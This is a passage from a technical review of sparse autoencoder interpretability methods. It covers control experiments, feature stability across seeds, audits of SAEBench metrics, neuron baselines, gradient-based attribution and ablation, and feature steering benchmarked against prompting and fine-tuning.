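Label scores and sparse probing depend only on when a feature is active, so they cannot detect a wrong decoder direction. A frozen or soft-frozen decoder is a weak control for them because the encoder can still learn freely. The fully random SAE did clearly worse on all three measures, so these measures respond to learning. But someone who saw only its scores of 0.694 and 0.744 might think it had learned something.

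The controls therefore show that respectable scores are easy to get, though trained features may still be better than random ones. *Sanity Checks* describes itself as a criticism of the evaluation methods, not of SAEs as such.

### Untrained language models

In another control, the SAE is trained the same way, but on activations from an untrained copy of the language model with random weights. This copy has learned no concepts, so any feature the SAE finds in it reflects the text or the network's architecture. The SAE can still find features because even random layers pass on information about which word they received.

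In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs on trained and untrained versions of Pythia-1B. SAEs on the trained version generally scored much higher. They had no advantage on one measure, TPP, perhaps because the classifiers in that test were already much less accurate on the untrained model. The researchers caution that most of their measures can only compare SAEs on the same model.

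In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) also compared SAEs on trained and untrained models, using GPT-2. SAEs on the untrained model could still get high label scores. But when the group retrained the SAEs with a different seed, a large share of the features reappeared on the trained model and very few did on the untrained one.

### Repeated training runs

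If a feature reflects something in the language model, a second SAE trained on the same activations should find it too. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this with 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and k = 64. They trained every SAE on the same billion tokens in the same order, varying only the random starting weights. They counted a feature as reappearing in another run if that run had a decoder direction whose cosine similarity with the feature's own was at least 0.7.

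On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of features were "stable", reappearing in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% were "unstable", reappearing in at most 5%. After ten times as much training, on 10 billion tokens, about 8% of features were still unstable.

Unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Removing unstable features affected the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when four times as many unstable features were removed to allow for their lower activity.

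This seems to conflict with Delisle and Tan's finding that the most influential features of a TopK SAE were often the least reproducible. The results may differ because Delisle and Tan removed features one at a time, which upsets the balance between features that cancel each other out, whereas removing many together may not.

The labels of unstable features also differed from those of stable ones. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the labels of unstable features and 11.3% of the labels of stable features, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0%, respectively. Unstable features tended to respond to punctuation, capital letters and fragments of words, and stable ones to phrases, grammatical roles and broader meanings. GPT-5 could tell from the label alone whether a feature was stable, with an accuracy of 0.88. Someone who has only one SAE can therefore treat a label about word fragments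 as a sign that the feature may be unstable.

The directions of the unstable features changed from run to run, but together they covered much the same part of the activation space, so these features are not pure noise. For example, suppose one SAE has three features with the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another has (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (2/3, −1/3, 2/3) and (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3). No direction in one set has a cosine above 0.67 with any direction in the other, so nothing matches at a threshold of 0.7, even though both sets span the same three-dimensional space.

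The group reproduced the effect with planted features. Of 100 features in 32 dimensions, 80 pointed in unrelated directions and 20 shared one plane. SAEs found the 80 in nearly every run, but found the 20 again only about a quarter of the time. When many features share a few dimensions, they can evidently be hard to tell apart, even if an SAE reliably finds the region they occupy.

The researchers do not claim that all unstable features in language models arise this way. The shared region is also large, with an effective dimension of about 60% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, so we can infer little about a feature's meaning from its being there.

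How often features reappear depends on the type of SAE. The table shows results for GPT-2 at similar values of L0. HierarchicalTopK trains one SAE to work at several values of k.

| SAE type | L0 | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
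| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |

TopK recovered the most features planted in artificial data in *Sanity Checks*, but here it is among the least reproducible. Its advantage also disappeared when *Sanity Checks* tested it on Gemma 2 2B, where partly random versions performed nearly as well as the fully trained SAE. A good result on artificial data is therefore not enough to recommend one type of SAE over another.

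A feature that reappears across training runs can still be wrong. All the runs share the same data and training objective, and a bias in either can produce the same wrong feature every time. Absorption, for example, lowers the loss whatever the seed. Repeated runs are therefore better at exposing features that arise by chance than at exposing systematic errors.

Combining several training runs can also produce a more stable SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of independently trained SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and initialized a new SAE with the 16,384 features that reappeared most often. After brief further training, the new SAE had far fewer unstable features than an ordinary one, explained nearly as much of the variance, and stayed competitive on benchmarks. The method requires training all the original SAEs first.

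### The SAEBench measures

Most papers that propose a new type of SAE compare it with older types on a set of standard measures. Karvonen and colleagues collected eight kinds of test in SAEBench and used them to compare more than 200 SAEs. The tests cover reconstruction, label scores, sparse probing, RAVEL, absorption and three tasks that involve removing information:

- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that has learned the wrong cue. It is trained only on male professors and female nurses, so it can rely on gender instead of profession. The test sets the features most associated with gender to zero and checks whether the classifier gets better at recognising the profession.
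- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses a separate classifier for each of several categories, such as four professions. It sets to zero the features most important for one category. That category's classifier should get worse, while the others should be unaffected.
- Unlearning suppresses features related to dangerous biology. The model should then fail questions on that subject but still answer questions on history or geography.

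The SCR score is the share of the possible improvement that the test achieves:

score = (accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (best possible accuracy − accuracy before)

If the biased classifier is right 60% of the time, one trained directly on profession is right 95% of the time, and removing the gender features raises the biased classifier's accuracy to 81%, the score is (0.81 − 0.60)/(0.95 − 0.60) = 0.6. The TPP score is how much accuracy falls for the chosen category minus the average fall for the others. If accuracy falls 20 points for nurses and an average of 4 points for the other professions, the score is 0.16.

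At a width of about 65,000 and an L0 between 20 and 200, Matryoshka SAEs did best on SCR, TPP, RAVEL and absorption, and nearly best on sparse probing, although their reconstructions were slightly worse. Several other types, designed mainly to improve reconstruction, were often hard to tell apart on the remaining measures.

The benchmark's scores can be misleading. In its first release, ReLU SAEs seemed to have less absorption than other types, but they had the most after the group improved how it trained them. The group believes the earlier result came from a large number of dead features.

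### How reliable the measures are

Chanin audited six of the SAEBench measures in 2026, including a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five. A good measure should give the same SAE the same score each time, should rise as an SAE trains, and should agree with the truth when the true features are known.

To measure the noise, Chanin scored one SAE five times with different seeds. If s is the standard deviation of the five scores, two SAEs scored once each must differ by about 3.93 × s for the difference to be distinguishable from noise.

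| Measure | Average score | Smallest meaningful difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, one feature | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Label score, 1,000 features | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, five datasets, one feature | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 features removed | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 features removed | 0.094 | 0.083 |

*Sanity Checks* reports label scores of about 0.87 and 0.90, each from a single run on 200 features. In Chanin's tests with 200 features, the standard deviation was about 0.01, so a difference of 0.03 is within the noise. The result rules out a large advantage for the trained SAE, but not a small one.

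Chanin built artificial versions of sparse probing, SCR and TPP and compared their scores with the ground truth for the 35 SAEs trained on planted features. Sparse probing scores agreed fairly well with how closely an SAE's directions matched the planted ones (rank correlations of 0.48 to 0.87 on most tasks), but they stopped distinguishing good SAEs from better ones. When probes used 16 SAE features, nearly all trained SAEs detected single planted features with more than 99% accuracy, although their directions differed widely in quality.

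TPP and SCR failed to track SAE quality reliably. At the usual setting of 10 removed features, TPP's correlation with true quality was −0.03. SCR's was 0.65, but a perfect SAE, built from the planted features, scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 features removed, SCR's correlation was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to get worse scores. On Gemma 2 2B, both scores also fell during SAE training when 500 features were removed. Chanin recommends against using either measure.

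This weakens part of the case for Matryoshka SAEs, since SCR and TPP were two of the four measures on which they did best. Their results on RAVEL and absorption are unaffected.

The remaining measures can separate very different SAEs but not similar ones. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, with three seeds each, and scored them on 34 measures, counting different settings separately. The choice of variant made a difference clearly larger than chance on only seven measures. Four of those measured reconstruction, two were the 113-dataset version of sparse probing with one and five features, and the last was RAVEL. On the ordinary version of sparse probing with one feature, a different variant scored best for each of the three seeds. A small improvement reported from a single run may therefore be due to chance.

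Chanin's audit could not compare RAVEL and label scores with planted features, because both need real text. Most of its tests on real activations also used a single language model, Gemma 2 2B.

### Comparison with plain neurons

All these tests check whether an SAE has found something real. That question doesn't arise for a language model's own neurons, because the model computes with them. Researchers turned to SAEs largely because neurons seemed too hard to interpret, a view that several groups disputed in 2026.

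In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that most neurons in modern language models are understandable as they are. He treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. Jobs that seemed unrelated often turned out to be related. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

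Cammarata says the 90% figure should not be taken as precise, since it depends on judgements about how to treat weak activations and what counts as "one thing". Labels for SAE features have the same problem, because a broad enough description will cover almost anything.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what neurons add to the output instead of what activates them. An active neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream. The paper reports that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases.

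One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was active on a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron appears to mix two unrelated topics if judged by its inputs, but its only effect on the output is to promote the word "John". An automatic description of when the neuron is active did not mention the name. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same gap between inputs and effects in SAE features. Because a neuron can show it too, some of the older evidence against neurons may reflect how researchers described them.

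Neurons also have to be sparse to be a practical alternative, because an explanation that involves thousands of them is hard to use. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, also calls neurons sparse, as well as predictable and easy to describe.

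inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, points out that the sparsity figures of Tigges and colleagues come from one model. In that model, keeping the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in the selected parts of each layer raised the loss by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai applied the same limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed grew about twentyfold. Larger models thus became sparser in relative terms while giving an analyst more neurons to read.

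Neurons avoid two of the problems in this section. They need no extra training, so they don't depend on an SAE's seed, and they leave no reconstruction error. But they cover only the MLPs, whereas an SAE on the residual stream also covers what attention contributes. A neuron's label also needs the same tests as a feature's label. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that selected neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but steered models about as well as trained methods. Neurons did well enough in these tests that an SAE should have to beat them as a baseline.

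### A checklist of controls

The following checks cover the main ways in which a feature or an SAE can look better than it is.

1. Train at least one more SAE with a different seed, and look for a decoder direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to the feature. One extra run should expose about 95% or more of the features that Gerasimov and colleagues call unstable.
2. Train the three frozen controls on the same data and with the same settings. Report the gap for each measure separately, as *Sanity Checks* recommends, and give each measure's score for pure guessing.
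3. Train an SAE on an untrained copy of the language model, and check whether it produces features with similar labels and scores.
4. Include a measure that depends on the decoder direction, such as RAVEL. Label scores and sparse probing would not change if every direction were wrong.
5. Score each SAE several times, and ignore differences smaller than the noise. Leave out SCR and TPP.
6. Find the neuron that best detects the same concept, and test it on the same texts.
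7. Before recommending a new type of SAE, test it on planted features with unequal frequencies, and report separately how many of the rare ones it recovers.

Someone who has downloaded an SAE can do the fourth and sixth checks without training another one. A second public SAE for the same layer can partly replace the first check. *Qwen-Scope*, for example, has two for each layer. A feature that appears in both is less likely to be an accident of one training run, though a feature missing from one may still be real because the two SAEs have different settings.

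## Finding which features affect the output

A feature can be active and accurately labeled without affecting the model's output. Its effect depends on how later layers use its decoder direction, so even a very active feature has no effect on a prompt where they don't use that direction.

In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) give an example from Gemma 2 9B. After "In Turkey, people commonly speak", the model gives "Turkish" a probability of 34.9%. A method based on activations ranked one feature first, but setting it to zero barely changed the probability. Zeroing the 23rd-ranked feature raised the probability to 40.3%, though it changed the activation only a quarter as much. They chose this example after their main analysis, so it shows that a feature's rank may not match its effect on the output, but not how often this happens.

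Activation strength is a better guide to a feature's overall effect. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.896 between a feature's strength and the total change in next-token probabilities, across 303 single-feature ablations in Pythia-410M. But an analyst usually wants to know which features led to one particular answer.

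### Ablation and the gradient shortcut

The direct test is ablation, which sets a feature to zero and runs the rest of the model again. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Input Activations*, define a feature's influence at one token as

influence = output's score with the feature − output's score with the feature set to zero

where the score is the model's logit, its raw score before conversion to a probability. Testing every value this way is slow. A prompt of 130 tokens with 100 active features on each would take 13,000 extra runs. The group's method, GradSAE, estimates all the influences from a single backward pass, the calculation that produces gradients during training.

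Let f(h) be the output's score when one feature has the value h at one token and everything else stays fixed. Close to h, the curve is nearly the same as its tangent line, so

f(0) ≈ f(h) − h × f′(h)

f(h) − f(0) ≈ h × f′(h)

The left side of the second line is the effect of ablation. The right side is the feature's value times the gradient of the output with respect to that value. GradSAE averages this product over the prompt's tokens and ranks only features with a positive average, which support the output. A feature that supports the output at one token and opposes it at another can therefore get a low score.

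The shortcut is exact only if f is a straight line. If f(h) = h² and h is 2, ablation lowers the output by 4, but the gradient is also 4, so the shortcut gives 2 × 4 = 8. The shortcut can also be far too low when a feature's effect has levelled off. If f(h) = 1/(1 + e^(−h)) and h is 6, ablation lowers the output from 0.998 to 0.5, but the curve is almost flat at 6, so the shortcut gives only 0.015. Integrated gradients reduce such errors by averaging the gradient over values between 0 and h, but they take several passes. For h², the average gradient is 2, which gives the correct answer of 2 × 2 = 4.

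Guo and colleagues checked gradient predictions against real ablations in four models. The predictions had the correct sign for 91–97% of the ablations that had any effect. But when they steered with a feature at five times its maximum activation, the predictions for most features were off by more than half. Gradient predictions are therefore much more reliable for estimating the effect of removing a feature than the effect of strong steering.

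Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, describe a version used at OpenAI that compares the activation with its average instead of with zero:

attribution = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here g is the gradient of the loss on a given completion, d is the feature's decoder direction, a is the activation and ā is the average activation over many texts. A feature that is always about equally strong gets little attribution. To isolate a behaviour, they subtract the attribution for a completion of the same prompt without that behaviour. They also distinguish attribution from the gradient alone, since an inactive feature can have a large gradient, meaning that raising it would make the completion more likely, even though it did not contribute to the completion.

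### Features that back each other up

Ablating one feature at a time can miss features that can substitute for each other. Suppose the output is a + b but cannot exceed 1, and features a and b both have a value of 1. Removing either one leaves the output at 1. The gradient is also zero, because small changes to a or b don't change the output. Ablation and the gradient therefore both give each feature an influence of 0, although removing both features lowers the output from 1 to 0. Separate influences can also overstate the combined effect. If the output is a × b, removing either feature lowers it by 1, so their separate influences add up to 2, but removing both also lowers it by only 1.

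Language models contain such backups. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that after researchers disabled one attention layer, another compensated by increasing its effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar but imperfect compensation for single attention heads. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) examined ten features for names in GPT-2. Removing one feature lowered the model's preference for the corresponding name by an average of 0.67 logits on prompts where that name was correct, but the model could still do the task after several were removed together.

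The backup may also be at another token. *Many Are My Names* (2026) reports that in a preliminary check, ablating a single feature rarely changed a behaviour known to be tied to it. One remedy, which *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) describes in its review of earlier work, is to remove the main components and then remeasure the others. In the first example above, b's influence rises from 0 to 1 once a is removed.

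*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Ma, Mei and Sala, 2026) measured how well the effects of single features add up. For each prompt, the researchers took the 16 most active features at one token and removed them in different combinations. Adding the separate effects ranked unseen combinations almost perfectly, with an average rank correlation of 0.978 over 18 settings. Including terms for pairs of features raised it to 0.996. Interactions between the strongest features at one token therefore seem small in these tasks, though the experiment could not detect backups at other tokens. Addition worked much less well for combined steering directions on the MMLU-Pro benchmark, where the correlation was 0.59, or 0.78 with pair terms.

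Ablation can also exaggerate a feature's importance, as with the cancelling features that Delisle and Tan found. In nine models, they removed only the part of each top feature that lay outside the activations' dominant direction. This had 71–107% of the effect of removing the whole feature, which fits their explanation that the features cancel outside that direction.

### Removing and swapping influential features

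Shu and colleagues tested GradSAE on Gemma 2 9B Instruct, using an SAE with 131,000 features on layer 9. They took questions from SQuAD, a dataset in which each answer is a few words from a short passage, and kept only those the model already answered correctly, so its score started at 100%. For each question, they ranked the features by their influence on the answer, set the top ones to zero on every token, and had the model answer again. They repeated this with the most active features and with the least influential ones. The table shows the percentage of answers that still matched exactly.

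| Number of features set to zero | Most influential | Most active | Least influential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.5 | 94.8 | 100 |
| 10 | 51.2 | 91.8 | 98.1 |
| 20 | 39.5 | 85.5 | 98.1 |
| 30 | 37.8 | 75.4 | 98.1 |
| About 51 | 30.6 | 53.4 | 98.2 |

Of the roughly 51 most active features, only 18% were also among the most influential. The most active features mainly reflected the passage. Two questions about the same passage shared 90% of their most active features but only 50% of their most influential ones. The two rankings differed more in later layers. In a test at layer 31, the number of features removed was about half the number active on the last token. Removing the most active features left 69.5% of answers correct, while removing the most influential left only 6.5%. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, removing the ten most active features left 80.0% of answers correct, and removing the ten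 most influential left 58.1%.

This comparison favours GradSAE, because its ranking uses the gradient of the same answer that the test is meant to disrupt. The result still shows that activation strength is a poor substitute for influence. It is weaker evidence of what the influential features do, because changing ten features on every token could disrupt an answer in many ways, and the researchers did not test random active features for comparison. The last column is also weak evidence for the method, because removing the ten least active features left 98.5% of answers correct.

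In a second test, the group tried to make the model answer a different question about the same passage while its prompt still contained the original one. They removed the original question's top features and inserted the other question's top features at the values they had for that question. GradSAE had the best F1 score, which gives partial credit for shared words, but it was only 10.2%, using ten features. Choosing the ten most active features instead gave 6.7%. With about 51 features, GradSAE's score fell to 4.6%, which the group attributes to less coherent output.

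These scores show little control over the answer, although Shu and colleagues conclude that GradSAE makes steering more reliable. Producing a different answer is harder than breaking the original one, which only requires removing something it depends on. Steering has to supply everything the new answer depends on, while the rest of the activation still reflects the original question.

GradSAE also needs the output it explains, because it takes the gradient of that output's score. It therefore can't rank the features behind an answer before the model has given it. Dupre la Tour and Mossing recommend using completions that the model itself produced, since the aim is to find what caused them.

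### Predicting an error and causing it

Researchers often look for the features behind a behaviour by checking which ones are most active when it occurs. Guo and colleagues prove that these observations are not enough, in general, to determine what changing a feature would do. Suppose two features always have the same value, and the output depends only on the second. The first predicts the output perfectly, but changing it alone has no effect. More text of the same kind would not help show which feature the output depends on.

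The group also used a linear probe to predict the effects of ablation. The probe got the sign right in only 17–35% of cases, compared with 91–97% for the gradient. This score makes the probe look more misleading than it was, because predictions of zero counted as wrong. The probe read only the last token, so it predicted zero for features that were active only on earlier tokens.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a similar gap for truthfulness. They told Gemma 2 9B Instruct to give false answers to true-or-false questions, then listed the features most aligned with a truth probe and the features to which the answer was most sensitive. Only 11–14% of the features were on both lists. Removing about 23 shared features flipped 10.5% of answers on average over five runs, compared with 5.9% for features only on the probe's list and 1.0% for random features.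 In the main experiment, removing 54 shared features flipped 27% of answers. Removing 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "true" to "false" and only 4 the other way. The features therefore affected the answer, but removing them did not make the model more truthful.

In October 2026, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, tested whether features that predict errors can also correct them. They used Gemma 3 1B and 4B on eight multiple-choice datasets, and worked as follows:

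1. They trained classifiers to predict errors from feature activations. At the last token of the prompt, the average AUROC was 0.715, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.
2. They filtered out features that strongly tracked the correct option's letter, the prompt template, the order of the answers, or the topic and wording. With some further requirements, this reduced 81,304 candidates to 2,205.
3. They ranked the remaining features by how well they predicted errors and kept the top 300. From these, they selected 55, mostly by how strongly and consistently their decoder directions favoured the correct answer or the strongest wrong one.
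4. On test questions, they set each feature to zero or to its average, or raised it by one, two or four standard deviations. They measured the change in the margin, which is the correct answer's score minus that of the strongest wrong answer.

When the group changed features on the question or the answer options, the selected features moved the margin by 0.187 on average, compared with 0.146 for random active features. Changing the selected features corrected only 35 initially wrong answers (0.189%), and changing the random features corrected only 8 (0.058%). The selected features also made 36 correct answers wrong, so they did not improve accuracy overall. At the last token, they moved the margin less than the random features did.

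The group also tested an adapted version of HalluSAE, a method that uses SAE features to detect hallucinations. Its features predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.775, but randomly chosen features reached 0.761. The HalluSAE features moved the margin by 1.76 on average, far more than the selected features did, but didn't correct significantly more answers. About 95.5% of the HalluSAE features failed the filter for surface patterns. They were also active on a much larger share of prompts than the other features, so the comparison is uneven.

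These results are strong evidence against assuming that a feature that predicts an error well also causes it. Features could still cause errors, because the study changed one feature at a time, and an error could depend on several features or persist because other features compensate for the changed one. The study also covered only two small models.

### The part the autoencoder misses

An ablation's result also depends on whether you keep the reconstruction error, e = x − x_hat. Shu and colleagues ran the model on x_hat alone, so their influence scores describe a model without e. Dropping e probably did little harm in their test, because exact match stayed at 100% after they removed the least influential feature.

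Many other studies add e back after changing the features, so an ablation subtracts only the chosen features' contributions from the original activation. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) used this method to ablate features for tasks that a model learns from examples in its prompt. Removing these features lowered accuracy in all 12 combinations of task and SAE type, and lowered it more than removing equally large sets of similarly active features did.

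However, e may contain some of the same information as the feature, and ablating the feature leaves that information in place. In *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026), the measured effect did not fall to zero even when the researchers removed every active feature, partly because of what the SAEs had missed. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) found that a linear formula could predict about half of the error vector from the activation. Leaving out either the predictable or the unpredictable part worsened the model's predictions in proportion to that part's size, so the model evidently uses what is in e. The model may therefore still be using a concept even if ablating its feature has no effect.

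The error also matters in attribution graphs, which trace effects from feature to feature through the layers. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that these graphs include the error as a separate node. This makes the replacement model behave exactly like the original, but only on the given prompt.

Changing a feature also changes the errors in later layers. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, studied this in pairs of TopK SAEs on adjacent layers. Setting one feature to zero changed which features were active in the next layer in 74–89% of cases. Standard attribution graphs don't capture these changes because they treat the set of active features as fixed.

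For example, suppose an SAE has two features, with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and keeps only the more active one (k = 1). It reconstructs the activation (1, 0.9) as (1, 0), leaving an error e of (0, 0.9). If an intervention moves the activation to (0.8, 0.9), the reconstruction becomes (0, 0.9) and e becomes (0.8, 0). The activation has moved by only 0.2, but the reconstruction has moved by about 1.35, and the change in e cancels most of that.

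Li's improved graph predicts which features will become active or inactive. On a pair of SAEs for Pythia-70M, it reduced the median relative error in predicted feature values from 0.739 to 0.121. But when Li put these values back into the model and left e unchanged, they predicted the effect on subject–verb agreement less accurately than the standard graph did. The average error was 0.285 logits, compared with 0.146 for the standard graph and 0.237 for predicting no change. This is one task on a very small model, but it shows that better predictions of feature values don't always give better predictions of behaviour. Rerunning the model after each intervention avoids this problem. It was also faster in Li's main timing test, taking 2.9 milliseconds for 48 interventions, compared with 10.3 for the improved graph.

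## Steering and training models with features

Researchers use features to change a model's behaviour in two ways. Steering raises or lowers a feature's activation while the model runs and leaves the weights unchanged. Training changes the weights, and researchers can use features as part of the training objective or to help write and choose the training examples. Both methods require an SAE, so they are worth the trouble only if they work better than simpler methods, such as writing a good prompt.

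### The steering procedure

Steering with a single feature takes four steps:

1. Find a feature. One way is to run texts with and without the desired property through the SAE and pick the feature whose average activation differs most. The other is to search the features' automatic labels.
2. Choose a strength α, and add the feature's decoder direction d to the activation h at the SAE's layer: h′ = h + αd. A negative α suppresses the feature.
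3. Let the model continue from the changed activation, and repeat the change at every token it generates.
4. Judge whether the text shows the concept, and whether it is still fluent and still answers the prompt.

In the earlier activation (2.6, 0.8), the second feature has a value of 1 and the direction (0.6, 0.8). Steering along this direction with a strength of 2 gives (3.8, 2.4). The encoder then assigns the feature a value of 3 and leaves the other features unchanged.

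A common variant, which Templeton and colleagues used, sets the feature to a fixed value c instead of adding a fixed amount. If the feature's current value is z and the reconstruction error stays in place, this amounts to

h′ = h + (c − z)d

so the change is smaller on tokens where the feature is already active.

*Qwen-Scope* gives one example of suppressing a feature and one of amplifying a feature. In the first, a Qwen3 model had answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. The team ranked the features active on that answer by strength, found a highly active one for Chinese, and suppressed it. The model then answered in English. In the second, amplifying a feature for classical Chinese made the model continue a modern story in a classical style. These two cases show that steering can work, but not how often it does.

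### Choosing the strength

Features differ in their typical activations, so the same α can be negligible for one feature and overwhelming for another. The steering benchmark *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) therefore sets α to a factor times the feature's maximum activation. For each concept, it tries 14 factors on ten instructions, using five of the instructions to choose the best factor and the other five to score it.

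A language model rates each steered answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 1, 2 and 2 give a score of 1.5. A single rating of 0 makes the whole score 0, as happens with a fluent answer that ignores the concept or a string of repeated keywords.

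Steering too strongly typically produces that kind of repetition. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, raised a feature for hair while Gemma 2 continued the words "She saw a". At a low strength, the text did not change. At the best strength, the model wrote about a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess. At a high strength, it repeated the word "hair".

Some features have no strength that works well for steering. For example, another feature in the same work was active on the word "primary". Steering with it at low and medium strengths had no visible effect, while a high strength made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary".

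Wu and colleagues found that, for every steering method they tested, models followed instructions less well as steering strength increased. The concept rating kept rising with strength in later layers, but in earlier layers it rose and then fell, so steering too strongly there also made the concept less apparent.

### SAE steering against prompting and fine-tuning

AxBench, released in January 2025, compared SAEs with other ways of making a model include a concept in its answers. Its 500 concepts per layer came from the published labels of Gemma Scope features, and it tested two layers in each of two instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models. The SAE method added the labelled feature's direction. For prompting, a language model wrote an instruction to include the concept. The other methods learned from up to 144 labelled examples per concept:

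- LoRA fine-tunes the model by training a small set of added weights.
- LoReFT learns a small edit to the model's activations.
- ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, learns one direction that both detects and steers the concept.
- Difference in means subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average activation with it.

| Method | Average | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 |
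|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.698 | 0.731 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.701 | 0.722 |
| LoRA | 0.615 | 0.602 | 0.580 | 0.637 | 0.641 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.633 | 0.509 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.297 | 0.178 |
| SAE | 0.165 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.177 | 0.151 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.108 | 0.099 | 0.095 | 0.091 |

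On average, the SAE scored less than a fifth as much as prompting, and less than a simple difference in means. But it beat some supervised methods, including a linear probe's direction.

Poor labels were probably part of the problem. Wu and colleagues note that the labels tend to describe single words and miss more abstract ideas. But when they used labelled examples to pick the feature that best detected each concept, the average score fell slightly, to 0.157, which suggests that a feature that detects a concept well doesn't necessarily steer the model towards it.

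### Selecting features by their effect on the output

Arad and colleagues replied that many of the features in AxBench were the wrong kind for steering. They distinguish input features, which respond to certain words in the text, from output features, which make the model write certain words. To find output features, they first compute the 20 tokens that a feature's decoder direction most promotes, with the same projection that Gur-Arieh and colleagues used for labels. They then raise the feature strongly on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and see how likely the model is to produce one of those tokens. For the highest-ranked of the 20,

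P = (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

output score = P with the feature raised − P without it

The feature for hair scored 0.81, and the feature for "primary" scored 0.000005. This test needs only one run of the model per feature and no examples of the concept. GradSAE instead ranks features by their influence on one particular answer.

Output scores were near zero in the first half of the model and rose in the last third, which suggests that later layers are better for steering. In a sample of features from all layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, about 60% scored below 0.01. Keeping only features that scored at least 0.9 roughly doubled the number of promoted tokens that appeared in the steered text. That test is partly circular, because it counts the same tokens that define the output score.

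AxBench is a more independent test because it measures whether the text contains the concept in the label. The table shows results for Gemma 2 9B.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as reported in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

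Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but that compares their selected features' scores with AxBench's published scores. Their rerun without selection scored much higher than AxBench had, possibly because it used different instructions or because the judging model is inconsistent. Compared with the rerun, selection raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. The comparison with LoRA also favours the SAE, because the selected scores leave out every concept whose feature failed the filter, while LoRA's score covers all of them. Even with selection, the SAE scored only about half as much as prompting.

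In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) improved the feature labels as well as the selection. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". They matched each feature to the tag that its activity best predicted, removed features with an output score below 0.001, and kept the 50 best matches. They also chose each feature's strength from 20 candidates. With these changes, the SAE came close to LoRA's AxBench score on Gemma 2 9B but still scored below prompting.

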